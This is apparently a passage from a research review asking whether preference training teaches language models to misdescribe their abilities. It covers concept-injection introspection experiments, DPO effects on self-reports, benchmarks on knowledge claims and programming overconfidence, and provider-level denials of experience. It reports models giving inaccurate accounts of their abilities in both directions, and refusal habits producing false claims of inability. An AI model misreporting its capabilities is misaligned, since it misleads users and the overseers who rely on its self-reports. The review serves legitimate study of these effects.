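*Learning Causal Transition Matrix for Instance-dependent Label Noise* (2024) looks instead for the cause of the mistakes. It divides each item into a part that determines the true label and a part that contributes to errors. It proves that the transition matrix, which gives the probability of each recorded label given the true one, is identifiable if the second part can be recovered. In a model's description of itself, that part might be the mention of a skill that raters doubt. But the mention can also give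 raters a good reason for doubt, as when a model claims to multiply forty-digit numbers without tools. The method also treats the labels of some reliable examples as true. If those examples are chosen because raters agree on them, they will include false denials of ability that raters agree are accurate.

Testing the model on five hundred multiplication problems would show whether it can multiply, which the labels alone cannot, and therefore whether 66 or 34 percent of the labels are wrong. By testing a range of abilities, including some that the model lacks, the developer could estimate both error rates and apply a correction such as the 22 percent cut-off. The estimates would be most reliable for the abilities tested and similar ones. Raters who are wrong about a model's arithmetic may be right about its translation, so a correction based on the arithmetic labels could introduce errors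 into the translation labels.

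## What training on denials does to a model

The fourth premise is that training turns raters' mistaken choices into a habit that the model carries over to questions nobody graded. *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Goldberg, 2023) makes an early argument of this kind about facts rather than abilities, building on a talk by John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led the creation of ChatGPT. The argument is that people who write example answers can't see what the model knows, so some of their examples will teach it to invent answers and others may teach it to withhold answers it knows.

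### Inventing and withholding

Suppose supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce a person's correct answer to a question about a minor election. If the model could already answer the question, the example does no harm. If it couldn't, it may memorise this one result, or it may learn more generally to answer confidently when it has no answer. Goldberg describes the opposite mistake in models trained on another model's replies. A model trained on GPT's output may learn to say "I don't know" to questions that it can answer but GPT couldn't.

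| | The example gives an answer | The example says "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| The model knows the answer | It learns to answer | It learns to withhold |
| The model doesn't know | It learns to invent | It learns to admit ignorance |

The same goes for abilities. An example reply of "I can't multiply large numbers" teaches a model to describe itself accurately, unless the model can multiply them, in which case it teaches false modesty.

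One commenter on Goldberg's essay pointed out that the supervised version of InstructGPT hallucinated less than the versions OpenAI later trained with human grades, which is the reverse of what the essay's argument predicts. Another replied that this held only for the largest model, and by a small margin. Others doubted that training a model on answers it doesn't know teaches it to make things up, because the training also changes what it knows. This objection is weaker for abilities. Training a model on enough examples of an election result will teach it the result, but training it to say it can multiply does not teach it to multiply, and training it to say it can't need not remove the skill.

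Goldberg's remedy is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answer and a rater scores it. One suggestion is to give a high score for a correct answer, a fairly low one for "I don't know" and a strongly negative one for a wrong answer. Suppose the scores are 1, 0 and −3. If a model has a 90 percent chance of being right, answering earns an average of 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, which is better than the 0 for "I don't know". But if raters mistakenly mark one in five correct answers as wrong, they mark the model's answers correct only 72 percent of the time, and answering earns an average of 0.72 − 0.28 × 3 = −0.12. "I don't know" now scores higher, even though the model is still right 90 percent of the time.

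Goldberg acknowledges that the theoretical case for reinforcement learning assumes a truthful teacher. Even with a truthful teacher, either kind of training might lead a model to say "I don't know" too often. Goldberg called this an open research question in 2023. Developers can reduce the risk by testing what the model knows before they write the examples.

### Planting a thought

Introspection, the ability to notice and report one's own internal states, is a useful case for studying denials. Many people assume language models lack it, and models often say they lack it too. Researchers can't check claims about feelings or consciousness, but they have found a narrower question about a model's internal states that they can test.

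The method, called concept injection, works on a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each of its layers computes as it processes text. To find a pattern for bread, researchers record the activations at one layer while the model reads about bread, and again while it reads something neutral. The difference is the pattern, or steering vector:

v = a(bread) − a(neutral)

They then start a new conversation that has nothing to do with bread and add the pattern to the activations h at that layer:

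h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. The prompt explains that a researcher may have injected a "thought", and asks the model whether it detects one and what it is about. In other trials the researchers inject nothing.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) used this method on several models. Some could notice and name an injected concept, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 generally did best. Lindsey stresses that the ability is highly unreliable, and found that the results depended on the models' post-training.

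In these experiments, the detection rate is how often the model answers yes after an injection, and the false alarm rate is how often it answers yes without one. A model that answers yes 40 percent of the time in both cases can't tell them apart. The researchers know when they injected something, so they know which denials are false.

### The default "No"

A base model has no particular tendency to deny an injection. In tests reported in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the base version of Google's Gemma 3 27B said yes in 42.3 percent of trials without an injection and in about 40 percent of trials with one. The finished assistant never reported an injection that wasn't there, but it detected only 10.8 percent of fairly weak injections. At that rate, if half the trials contained an injection, about 47 percent of its denials would be false.

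The researchers traced these answers to two groups of features, or recurring patterns in the activations. "Gate" features push the model towards "No" by default. "Evidence carrier" features respond to the injection and suppress the gates, which allows the model to answer "Yes". The base model has no such circuit, so the default "No" must have developed in later training.

To find out when, the researchers tested OLMo-3.1-32B, whose makers publish a version from each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the model still raised many false alarms and said yes less often with an injection than without one. After DPO, which trains on preference pairs, it raised about zero false alarms and detected injections at a moderate rate. The researchers then trained the supervised version themselves on 5,000 preference pairs, using several variants of DPO.

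| Further training | Detection rate minus false alarm rate |
|---|---|
| None | −11.5 points |
| DPO | +14.4 points |
| DPO with the labels assigned at random | +0.6 points |
| DPO with every label reversed | −21.8 points |
| Supervised training on the preferred answers alone | −13.5 points |

Training on the preferred answers alone produced no improvement. The model improved only when trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers with the correct labels. This supports the claim in the fourth premise that labels on preference pairs can change what a model reports about itself.

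Preference training in general can apparently produce a default denial, so the labels may not need to contain an opinion about introspection. The pairs covered mathematics, code, science and other ordinary subjects, and no single subject was necessary. Training only on multilingual pairs produced a difference of +14.9 points, while training only on safety pairs produced +3.8. Raters comparing two translations are unlikely to have been thinking about whether a model can inspect its own activations.

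The DPO training that taught OLMo to say no by default also enabled it to tell injected trials from normal ones. The supervised version said yes more often, but its answers were less accurate than guessing. DPO therefore made the model more accurate about itself, although someone who counted only false denials would conclude the opposite.

### Rewarding the opposite answer

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also reports a more direct test of how preference pairs affect denials, though it trains models out of denials instead of into them. The researchers used DPO to train separate copies of each of five finished assistants on different sets of about 1,000 preference pairs, then repeated the injection test. The assistants were OLMo-3.1-32B, Gemma 3 27B and three smaller models, Ministral-8B, Yi-1.5-9B and Qwen2.5-14B.

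GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote four of the sets from about 30 topics that the researchers supplied. A program checked that the two answers in each pair differed in the intended way.

| What the set rewarded | What it penalised | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Saying that the model has emotions or experiences | A stock denial | Better detection in four of the five models |
| Saying that something in the model plays the role of a human feeling | Saying that an AI, unlike a person, can't have one | Better detection in all five |
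| Expressing surprise, awe or delight | A flat, competent tone | More detections, but far more false alarms |
| Tentative wording such as "perhaps" | Firm wording, half of it affirming and half denying | No effect |

The fifth set contained ordinary preference pairs, to check whether any further training would have the same effect. Gemma and Qwen improved most with the affirming sets, and OLMo improved least. Ministral was the one exception in the first row.

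The effect depended on whether the preferred answer affirmed or denied an inner state. False alarms stayed near zero, so the affirming sets had not taught the models to say yes to everything. The tentative wording in the fourth set had no effect, which suggests that the affirming sets did not work by making the models less sure of their denials. Supervised training on the same data failed again, and often left a model claiming to detect thoughts whether or not there were any.

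The effect matters for the fourth premise because it carried over from one kind of question to another. The pairs dealt with topics such as emotion and experience, while the test asked whether a researcher had tampered with the activations. Nobody can establish whether "I feel something like delight" is true of Gemma, but rewarding sentences like it made Gemma more accurate on a question with a known answer. The models seem to have learned a general willingness to report on themselves. A rater who penalises claims of emotion, perhaps with good reason, might reduce that willingness in the same way.

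That last step is an inference, because no model in the experiment was trained to deny more. Showing that preference pairs can remove a denial does not prove that they caused it. The conditions were also unusually favourable, since every pair in the affirming sets favoured the same kind of answer and the models were trained on nothing else at this stage. In ordinary training, pairs about the model itself would be a small minority, raters would disagree about them, and thousands of other pairs might have conflicting effects.

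The denials may come more from refusal training than from raters' beliefs. Weakening Gemma's general tendency to refuse raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 percent and false alarms from 0 to 7.3 percent. A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests may also treat questions about its inner life as something to refuse. Anthropic's *Won't vs. Can't* reported a similar case in which Claude said it couldn't draw a bomb but drew a cat.

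### Telling a model that introspection is possible

If a denial rests on something like a mistaken belief, correct information should weaken it. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Latent Introspection* with a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen. They changed only what the model read before answering, without training it.

The researchers injected a concept while the model processed the first exchange of a conversation, then removed it before asking their question. They fixed the model's reply in that exchange in advance, so it couldn't infer anything from odd writing of its own. Any trace of the injection had to come from what the model stored while processing the exchange.

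With no extra information, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.3 percent after an injection and 0.2 percent without one. Someone who saw only its answers would have concluded that it noticed nothing. But Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also translated the activations of intermediate layers into the words those activations favoured. Around layer 60 of 64, the probability of "yes" after an injection came close to 100 percent, and the last two or three layers lowered it again.

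The researchers then gave the model a document that explained how information about earlier activations could reach a later answer, along with the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" after an injection rose to 39.9 percent, while false alarms rose only to 0.8 percent. The model already had some information about the injections, and about a page of text was enough to get it to use that information in its answers.

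Other results from the same study fit this explanation less well. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues averaged each model's accuracy on injected trials and on normal trials, so guessing scores 50 percent. The document raised the 32-billion-parameter Qwen from 50.1 to 69.6 percent, and a larger Qwen reached 88.6 percent with it. But Meta's Llama 3.3 70B scored 75.2 percent without the document and 37.9 percent with it, which is worse than guessing. If a false belief about introspection had been holding Llama back, the document should have raised its accuracy.

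The wording of the question mattered just as much. When the researchers asked the smaller Qwen only whether some concept seemed particularly salient, without mentioning how they might have put it there, the model scored 68 percent with no document. Every document they tried improved on that, including one about gardening. Meaningless filler text worked best, at 84 percent. Filler can't correct a mistaken belief, so some of the improvement must have another cause. Perhaps the vaguer question doesn't set off the stock denial, because it doesn't sound like a question about whether machines have minds.

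A document can also make a model more likely to say it detects an injection without making it better at detecting one. When Qwen was asked the more exact question after reading a poetic text about attention, it gave "yes" a probability of 47 percent with nothing injected, and an injection lowered that probability. Anyone hoping to reduce false modesty with an encouraging text would need to count false alarms too.

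### What the models detect

Whether any of this amounts to introspection is in dispute, and the answer affects whether a model's denial is false.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection test with 821 concepts on two much larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer for each, Qwen detected 53.9 percent of injections and Llama 31.7 percent, with no false alarms in the 80 normal trials. Both were far worse at naming the injected concept. "Apple" made up 74.8 percent of Qwen's wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3 percent. The models seemed to register that something was unusual and then fill in a common, concrete, pleasant word. If they had dimly perceived the concept itself, their wrong guesses should have resembled it.

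Lederman and Mahowald still count this as introspection, though the model detects only that something is wrong. They compare it to a well-known theory of human introspection, in which people notice that something has happened in their minds and make up the details afterwards. But their checks show how much of the effect can come from a general tendency to answer "yes". At many layers, Qwen with an injected thought was as likely to say that another model had received one as to say that it had received one itself. Even at a layer where it reported its own injections more often than another model's, it claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29 percent of trials and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16.3 percent. It detected real injections at a higher rate than either of these, so some of the effect remained.

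Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found a similar mixture, with injections hardly changing answers to plain factual questions but moving answers to questions people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 points. *Introspection or entropy?* also compares the shift on the introspection question with that on unrelated questions, and argues that current open models do not meet the conditions for introspection.

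Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, extend the objection by requiring that a test be impossible to pass using clues in the text alone, and that passing depend on the model representing its own processing, not just doing the task. When they asked models whether their activations had been tampered with or their input had been oddly changed, the models could not reliably tell. They conclude that the models are detecting anomalies in general. Song, Lederman and colleagues, in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, set a comparable standard. They say a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less.

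The most recent review, Shiller's *LLM Introspection* (2026), is no more favourable. Shiller repeated the existing experiments on a wide range of models and examined how the models' accuracy relates to denials that come from a model's picture of itself as an AI. The results were "fairly messy", and Shiller found that other factors could account for much of what looked like introspection. Shiller does not rule out introspection in the leading companies' own models, which outsiders can't examine in the same way.

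A rater who believes that language models can't introspect might prefer the answer "I have no way of observing my internal states". If Singh and colleagues are right, the rater may be right too, and a model that learns this answer is not being falsely modest. But the answer "I can't tell when anything unusual has happened to my processing" understates what models can do, because they have detected such changes many times without a false alarm. Rewarding the first answer could easily teach the second, since the two sound alike and the effect of the training pairs in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* carried over between less similar questions.

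None of these studies measured what raters believed, so the denials may have come from somewhere else. Šekrst found stock denials in the example answers, before anyone had compared two replies. Developers may also have a policy of training models not to claim to have minds. The resulting denials could look exactly like those that began with a rater's mistake.

### Whether denials spread to other abilities

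Schulman gives the clearest report of a denial spreading in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, an interview with Patel. Early versions of ChatGPT would claim to have sent an email or offer to call an Uber, though they could do neither. OpenAI wrote a small number of examples, about 30 as Schulman remembered it, in which the model explained that it didn't have a particular ability. Even though these were mixed in with all the other training data, the model began to deny all sorts of other abilities that the examples didn't mention.

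The training succeeded, since these denials were true, or at least were what OpenAI wanted. It also suggests that a model may need very little data to learn a general habit of denial. If 1 percent of the 33,000 prompts that InstructGPT's raters graded had concerned the model's abilities, that would have been 330 prompts, about ten times the number of Schulman's examples. The comparison is loose, because the 30 examples all taught the same lesson, while raters' choices would be mixed.

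Schulman described the episode from memory and didn't give figures for how far the denials spread or say whether the model started to deny things it could do. The model may have learned something specific, such as that it can't act outside the conversation. That lesson would apply correctly to emails, taxis and restaurant bookings, and would not affect its claims about multiplication.

Other habits from fine-tuning do generalize far beyond the training examples. Schulman also told Patel that a model fine-tuned only on English conversations behaves well in Spanish, and that one fine-tuned only on text behaves reasonably with images. In his account, the model adopts a helpful character and then does the right thing in different languages. If denying abilities becomes part of that character, the model could also deny them in situations that have little to do with the original examples.

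Training a model to deny consciousness can change what it says about other things. According to Keeling (2026), in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs and values*, safety training that discourages a model from attributing a mind to itself also makes it less likely to attribute minds to animals and natural objects or express spiritual beliefs. Undoing the suppression reversed these changes without impairing the model's ability to reason about what other people think. The effect spread across subjects rather than skills, though no developer set out to change the model's view of animals.

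A simple calculation shows what determines how far a denial spreads. Let f be the log of the odds that the model denies an ability instead of claiming it. Rewarding a denial about multiplication moves the model's weights in the direction that raises f for multiplication fastest, which is its gradient, ∇f. For a small step, the effect on a question about division is

change in f(division) ≈ t × change in f(multiplication)

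t = ∇f(multiplication) · ∇f(division) / |∇f(multiplication)|²

If t is 1, the log odds of a denial about division rise as much as those for multiplication, and if t is 0 they don't change. Suppose the model denies each ability 10 percent of the time, and training adds 2 to the log odds for multiplication. Denials about multiplication then rise to 45 percent. If t stays at 0.5 throughout training, denials about division rise to 23 percent, even though no rater saw a question about division.

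No one has measured t for self-descriptions, and it would change over a long training run. It is probably higher when denials share their wording. "As an AI language model, I can't" can begin a denial of any skill, so rewarding those words on one question makes them more likely on others. Rewarding a specific reply, such as "I drop a digit in about one long product in ten", has little effect on answers about translation.

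*Kimi's Room (Preliminary Results)* (Kalfus, 2026) describes an experiment that comes close to testing this. Kalfus gave Qwen3-32B a long argument that language models can't feel emotion and collected 1,200 of its answers. Kalfus then trained the model on those answers with the argument removed, which made the denial part of the model instead of a response to the argument. Kalfus trained a second copy the same way, using an argument that it can't count letters.

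The second copy is more relevant here because anyone can test letter counting with a list of words. In the experiment, though, it served as a comparison for questions about emotion. To test whether false modesty spreads, someone would need to ask such a copy about spelling, arithmetic and translation, and compare its claims with its scores before and after training. The training method would also have to change, because Kalfus used supervised training. The injection experiments showed that supervised training can affect self-reports very differently from training on preference pairs.

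If a finished model denies many abilities, that would not show that one denial had spread to the rest, because the model may have learned each one separately. *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 2026) suggests that models may form their picture of themselves largely from pretraining text about earlier models. If so, a model could learn to deny that it can multiply, divide or translate from old descriptions of systems that were bad at all three.

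## Whether current models understate their abilities, and why

According to the fifth premise, models end up describing themselves as less able than they are. This can be tested by comparing what a model claims with what it does, without knowing what raters believed or how training went. The results so far are mixed. OpenAI's GPT-5 often denies knowing facts that it gets right, but every model in a study of programming overestimated how many tasks it would solve.

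Evidence of false modesty would not show what caused it. Mistaken raters could be responsible, but so could old web text, training to refuse requests, or a company's decision about how its model should talk about itself.

### Facts that GPT-5 says it does not know

Testers may check whether a language model can forecast share prices by asking it to "predict" past ones. The model might recall those prices from its training text, so some testers ask it what it can already recall. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can answer that question correctly in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*. They built FinDendro, a collection of 2,226 dated facts about the United States from 1999 to 2026, including the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, month-end share prices of 50 large companies, and monthly economic figures such as inflation.

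The researchers used two separate multiple-choice questions for each fact. One offered only values, such as 2.8, 3.0, 3.2 and 3.4 percent for inflation in June 2023. The other offered each value twice, once with "I know this value" and once as a best guess after "I do not know this value". The researchers measured accuracy with the first question and claims of knowledge with the second.

A model can often get a monthly figure right by repeating the previous month's, so the accuracy score excludes those cases. It also adjusts for the Federal Reserve's tendency to leave rates unchanged. The score covers 1,340 facts, and guessing would get about 27 percent of them right.

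| Model | Correct answers | Claims to know | Correct when it claims to know | Correct when it says it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 69% | 40% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

GPT-5 looks the most modest, and the two small Qwen models, from Alibaba, overclaim almost as heavily as GPT-5 underclaims. But comparing the first two columns exaggerates the modesty. The claims cover all 2,226 facts, including the easy ones that the accuracy score leaves out. Other figures in the paper imply that GPT-5 claimed to know about 45 percent of the 1,340 scored facts, not 38 percent. Some correct answers must also be lucky guesses. If a model knows a share k of the facts and guesses blindly at the rest, then

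k + 0.27(1 − k) = share of correct answers

For GPT-5, this makes k about 67 percent. The table applies both corrections to the four larger models.

| Model | Estimated share known | Share it claims to know | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67% | 45% | +22 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37% | 36% | +1 point |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 29% | +3 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 22% | 52% | −30 points |

Only GPT-5 still clearly seems to understate its abilities. DeepSeek's gap is small because its errors in the two directions roughly cancel, not because its self-assessments are accurate. It was wrong on a third of the facts it said it knew and right on nearly half of those it said it didn't know.

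Even GPT-5's gap might come from a strict standard for "knowing". Suppose a model is 70 percent sure of each of 100 facts, and its confidence is accurate. If it says "I know" only when it is at least 90 percent sure, it will say it doesn't know any of them, yet get about 70 right. The figures for different kinds of fact fit this explanation. GPT-5 picked the correct share price 59 percent of the time but claimed to know only 5 percent of the prices. For instance, it said it did not know Intel's closing price for January 2021, then picked the correct $55.51. A rough memory of the price would have been enough, because the options were about a typical month's movement apart. For interest-rate decisions, which could only be a rise, a cut or no change, none of the four larger models knew much more than it claimed.

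Still, GPT-5's denials would mislead most users. For dates before about September 2024, when its knowledge ends, it correctly answered 75 percent of the questions it said it couldn't answer. Few people would expect that after such a denial. For later dates it got 33 percent right, close to guessing, so those denials were mostly accurate.

### One estimate for two very different models

Variengien asked about overall ability instead of single facts, in a set of quick experiments from December 2026. Models estimated their own scores on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Recent models put themselves too low. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 gave an estimate similar to that of Claude Haiku 5.5, which belongs to the company's small, cheap tier. Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra top the index, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2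 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

The models also couldn't identify their own tier or version, only their family, such as Claude. In ordinary chat products, they get this information from the system prompt, a set of instructions the developer places before the conversation.

Variengien then gave the models web access and let them write code to test themselves, but they barely changed their estimates. When they did, it was mostly because they had worked out when their training data ended and assumed they must be a model released after that date.

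An index score is an unusual kind of self-description because it depends on a scale whose top keeps moving, so a model could estimate its score badly and still report correctly whether it can multiply. A high score can also overstate a model's practical ability. When Hong tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, none met the standard expected of an employee.

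### Overconfidence about programming

The strongest evidence that models don't generally understate their abilities comes from three programming experiments by Barkan and colleagues. In the first, models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks before trying it. The researchers turned off the models' reasoning so that no model could solve a task before giving its estimate. Every model expected to solve more tasks than it did. The more capable Claude models overestimated themselves less, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

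The second experiment offered each model nine contracts in a row. For each contract, the model could decline or accept a programming task, earning $1 if it succeeded and losing $1 if it failed. The researchers chose tasks so that each model could do half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. Even after repeated failures, every model predicted that it would succeed more than half the time.

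Some models nevertheless became more careful about what they accepted. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half, the ideal share, although its stated confidence had fallen much less. An observer could therefore have judged it accurate or overconfident about its limits, depending on whether they saw only its decisions or only its stated confidence.

In the third experiment, ten models worked on 499 multi-step software problems and gave a new estimate after each step. All were overconfident, including reasoning models such as GPT-5.1. Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so.

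Models don't generally rank themselves below other AI systems either. *Strangers to Themselves*, by Blandfort and Pawar, compared models' answers to questions about "you" with their answers to the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". On six evaluations of harmful conduct, models put their own rate of bad behaviour 15 percentage points lower than that of AI agents in general. When they could see the exact test items, the difference was 9 points. On a test of academic subjects, where a high score is good, they gave themselves higher scores than AI agents in general. The researchers added this comparison after seeing their main results, so it is exploratory.

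In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025), 28 models played a strategy game against opponents described as humans, other AI models or AI models "like you". Twenty-one models played as if AI opponents were more rational than humans. Of those, 20 played, on average, as if opponents like themselves were slightly more rational than other AI models.

These comparisons show how models rank themselves, but not whether they underestimate their abilities. Suppose a model scores 90 percent on a test, but predicts 65 percent for itself and 60 percent for a typical AI system. It has rated itself 5 points above the typical system even though it underestimated its own score by 25 points.

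### Broad statements and specific forecasts

Variengien's models underestimated their overall ability, while Barkan and colleagues' models overestimated their chances of success on particular tasks. This difference might come from how broad the question is. A broad question such as "Can you do arithmetic?" may prompt a stock denial, while a specific problem may look easy enough to attempt.

FinDendro doesn't fit this pattern, because GPT-5 was too modest about individual facts. How a model is asked to answer may matter as much as how broad the question is. Barkan and colleagues asked for percentages, which can be compared directly with results. Qian and colleagues asked for a choice between "I know" and "I don't know", so the result depends on how confident a model must be before it says it knows. "I can't do that" is also a yes-or-no statement, so a model that says it may sound too modest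 even when it has a good idea of its success rate.

Whether a model understates its abilities probably also depends on how strong it is. Suppose a series of models all claim to solve 70 percent of a type of task. An early model that solves 50 percent overclaims by 20 points, and a later one that solves 90 percent underclaims by 20, even if raters made no mistakes. The newest models in Barkan and colleagues' study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, while Variengien tested models from late 2026, so some of the disagreement between the two studies could reflect a year of progress.

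But a model can judge its abilities more accurately in some subjects than in others. GPT-4o was overconfident about software problems, yet its claims about financial facts were nearly accurate after the corrections for guessing and easy facts. No known study has compared both a model's broad statements and its specific forecasts about the same skill with its actual performance, so the idea that the statements and forecasts err in opposite directions remains a guess.

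### Five possible causes

If models such as GPT-5 and Fable 5.2 do understate themselves, there are at least five possible explanations. Each predicts a different pattern.

| Possible cause | Where understatement should be greatest |
|---|---|
| Pretraining text about older, weaker models | Skills that have improved since people wrote the text |
| A generic picture of AI assistants | Models that are stronger than a typical assistant |
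| Refusal training | Subjects close to those the model has learned to refuse |
| A developer's policy on self-description | One developer's models, on subjects the policy covers |
| Rater misconceptions | Skills that raters wrongly doubt |

More than one of these causes may affect the same model, and they can influence one another. For example, raters read the same articles about AI that end up in pretraining data, and a company's policy may reach the model through the instructions the company gives raters.

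### Old text and borrowed self-knowledge

Variengien favours old pretraining text as the explanation for why models understate their abilities, because they seem to learn little about themselves from the millions of very hard tasks they attempt in training. At the pace of progress METR reported in 2026, a model that describes itself using year-old text could understate the length of the tasks it can complete by a factor of ten.

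However, outdated text doesn't easily explain the results on programming, because the models that Barkan and colleagues tested had also learned from text about weaker predecessors and still overestimated themselves.

A generic picture of AI assistants could make a strong model too modest and a weak one too boastful. It would also explain why Fable and Haiku gave similar estimates. In Blandfort and Pawar's test of academic subjects, a model that saw the exact questions predicted which subjects it would do well in with a correlation of 0.43. Averaging other models' measured scores gave 0.83. Models mostly do worst in the same subjects, so the test was a limited measure of what any one model knows about itself, but the models' own forecasts were still much less accurate than the average.

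Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, found something similar for knowledge of names. To create NameRank, a score for how widely AI models recognise a person or thing, they asked 36 models about 4,685 people, software tools and other named entities. They counted a name as recognised only if the model gave a specific, correct fact about it. They then asked models which of two names they recognised better.

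A model's answers correlated at about 0.6 with how many of the 36 models knew a name, but almost not at all with the model's own record on the names it knew. The rankings from three developers' models agreed with one another at about 0.9, more closely than any agreed with measured recognition. Li and Shi conclude that models' answers reflect how famous a name is rather than how well the models know it. The correlation with a model's own record may be low partly because it covers only names the model knew, which leaves less variation to predict. The test also doesn't show whether models claim too much or too little overall.

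Models can even give another model's name as their own. *Who do LLMs self identify as* reports a test in which about 60 percent of 190 models gave a wrong name at least once, although the median model did so in under 1 percent of its answers. For a time after ChatGPT's release, almost any model trained as an assistant would say that OpenAI had made it. *Some models don't identify with their official name* suggests that a model can also pick up a competitor's persona when its developer trains it on the competitor's answers. A model could pick up another system's stated limits in the same way.

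FinDendro also found that Llama's accuracy fell to the level of guessing for facts from after mid-2021, but it kept claiming to know facts from as late as early 2023. Meta gives its knowledge cutoff as December 2023. Llama may have based its claims on an idea of what it should know instead of on what it remembered.

Borrowed self-knowledge cannot be the whole explanation. If every model relied on the same picture of AI assistants, they should all have claimed to know about the same share of FinDendro's facts, but the weakest claimed the most. Models also have some information about their own limits. GPT-5 was right far more often on the facts it claimed to know than on those it said it didn't know. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know* had models play a game in which they could answer a question or delegate it. Eight of 11 chose better than chance on difficult multiple-choice questions,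 though models did so much less often on short factual ones.

### Training to refuse or hold back

Claude's claim in Anthropic's *Won't vs. Can't* that it couldn't draw a bomb is the clearest example of a false denial that refusal training may have caused. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* found that models are poor at predicting their own refusals, so they may not recognise when a refusal causes them to deny an ability.

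Refusal training does not explain FinDendro's results well, because a past inflation rate is not dangerous information. Training against made-up answers is a better candidate. Barkan and colleagues mention work that trains models not to answer when they are uncertain. Suppose a scoring scheme like Goldberg's gives one point for a correct answer, takes away three for a wrong one, and gives zero for "I don't know". Answering then raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75 percent. A model trained this way would learn to say "I don't know" even when it had a 70 percent chance of being right.

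This would look a lot like GPT-5's behaviour, including its high accuracy on the facts it does claim to know. It could also happen without raters making any mistakes, since they might check every answer correctly and penalise errors heavily. But this explanation is speculative, because Qian and colleagues studied only GPT-5's answers, not how OpenAI trained it.

### Company policy and denials of experience

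The best evidence that developers shape how their models describe themselves comes from questions about inner experience. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (DeTure, 2026) introduced DenialBench, which tested 115 models from more than 25 providers in about 40 conversations each. In each conversation, the model chose a creative writing prompt "purely for your own enjoyment", wrote a response to it, then described the quality of its thinking during the task and rated it on 16 scales, such as cool to warm. An AI judge recorded whether the model denied having preferences or experiences.

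Models denied having preferences in 11.4 percent of conversations, and in 18 percent they denied having experience when asked in the final survey. Most models rarely did either, but rates differed sharply between providers. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models denied both in 82 to 95 percent of conversations, and OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, did so almost as consistently. Meta's Llama models almost never denied either. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 denied having preferences 5 percent of the time but denied having experience in the survey 85 percent of the time. DeTure takes this clustering by provider as a sign that the denials reflect company policy.

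These denials cannot be scored as false, and DeTure says the benchmark measures whether a model's statements are consistent, not whether they are accurate. DeTure does argue that a model misdescribes itself if it says it has no preferences and then chooses a prompt. But that choice does not show a preference, because a model that has to name a prompt will name one, as would a program that picks at random.

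Factors other than policy could also explain the clustering. Each company has its own raters, instructions and training data, and any of these could make its models alike. Šekrst traced OLMo 2's denials to both the example answers and the preference pairs. Even in this case, it is unclear whether someone chose the denials or they came with answers from another source.

DeTure argues that a model trained to misdescribe its inner states can't be trusted to describe itself on other subjects. But models that deny having experiences don't seem to be more modest about what they know. Qwen 3.5 models were among the most consistent in denying experience in DenialBench, yet Qwen3.5-9B claimed to know 69 percent of FinDendro's facts and got only 37 percent of the scored ones right. Llama, at the other extreme in DenialBench, also overclaimed knowledge. The comparison is rough because DenialBench's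 smallest models had about 21 billion parameters, while the Qwen model in FinDendro has nine billion.

FinDendro shows how easily an instruction can change what a model says it knows. When Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 to answer as if it were the end of the month before the one in question, the share of facts it claimed to know already fell from 39 to 1 percent, while its accuracy only fell from 76 to 75 percent. Llama's claims fell from 63 percent to zero, but DeepSeek's rose from 37 to 46 percent. GPT-5 and Llama were doing as they were told, so their denials were not false modesty in the ordinary sense. A developer's standing instruction to be modest could have a similar effect without removing any knowledge.

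### The case for rater misconceptions

None of this evidence specifically identifies raters' mistaken beliefs as the cause. Other studies support individual steps in the argument, but nobody has shown that a particular false belief among raters caused a released model to falsely deny an ability.

The subjects on which models are modest do little to show whether raters' mistaken beliefs caused the modesty. GPT-5 was especially modest about share prices, and raters may well doubt that a chatbot can recall one from 2006. But raters can look up a share price, so they are more likely to discover their mistake than if they were grading a statement such as "I can multiply four-digit numbers". The model could also learn the same modesty from entirely accurate grades if raters penalise wrong figures heavily.

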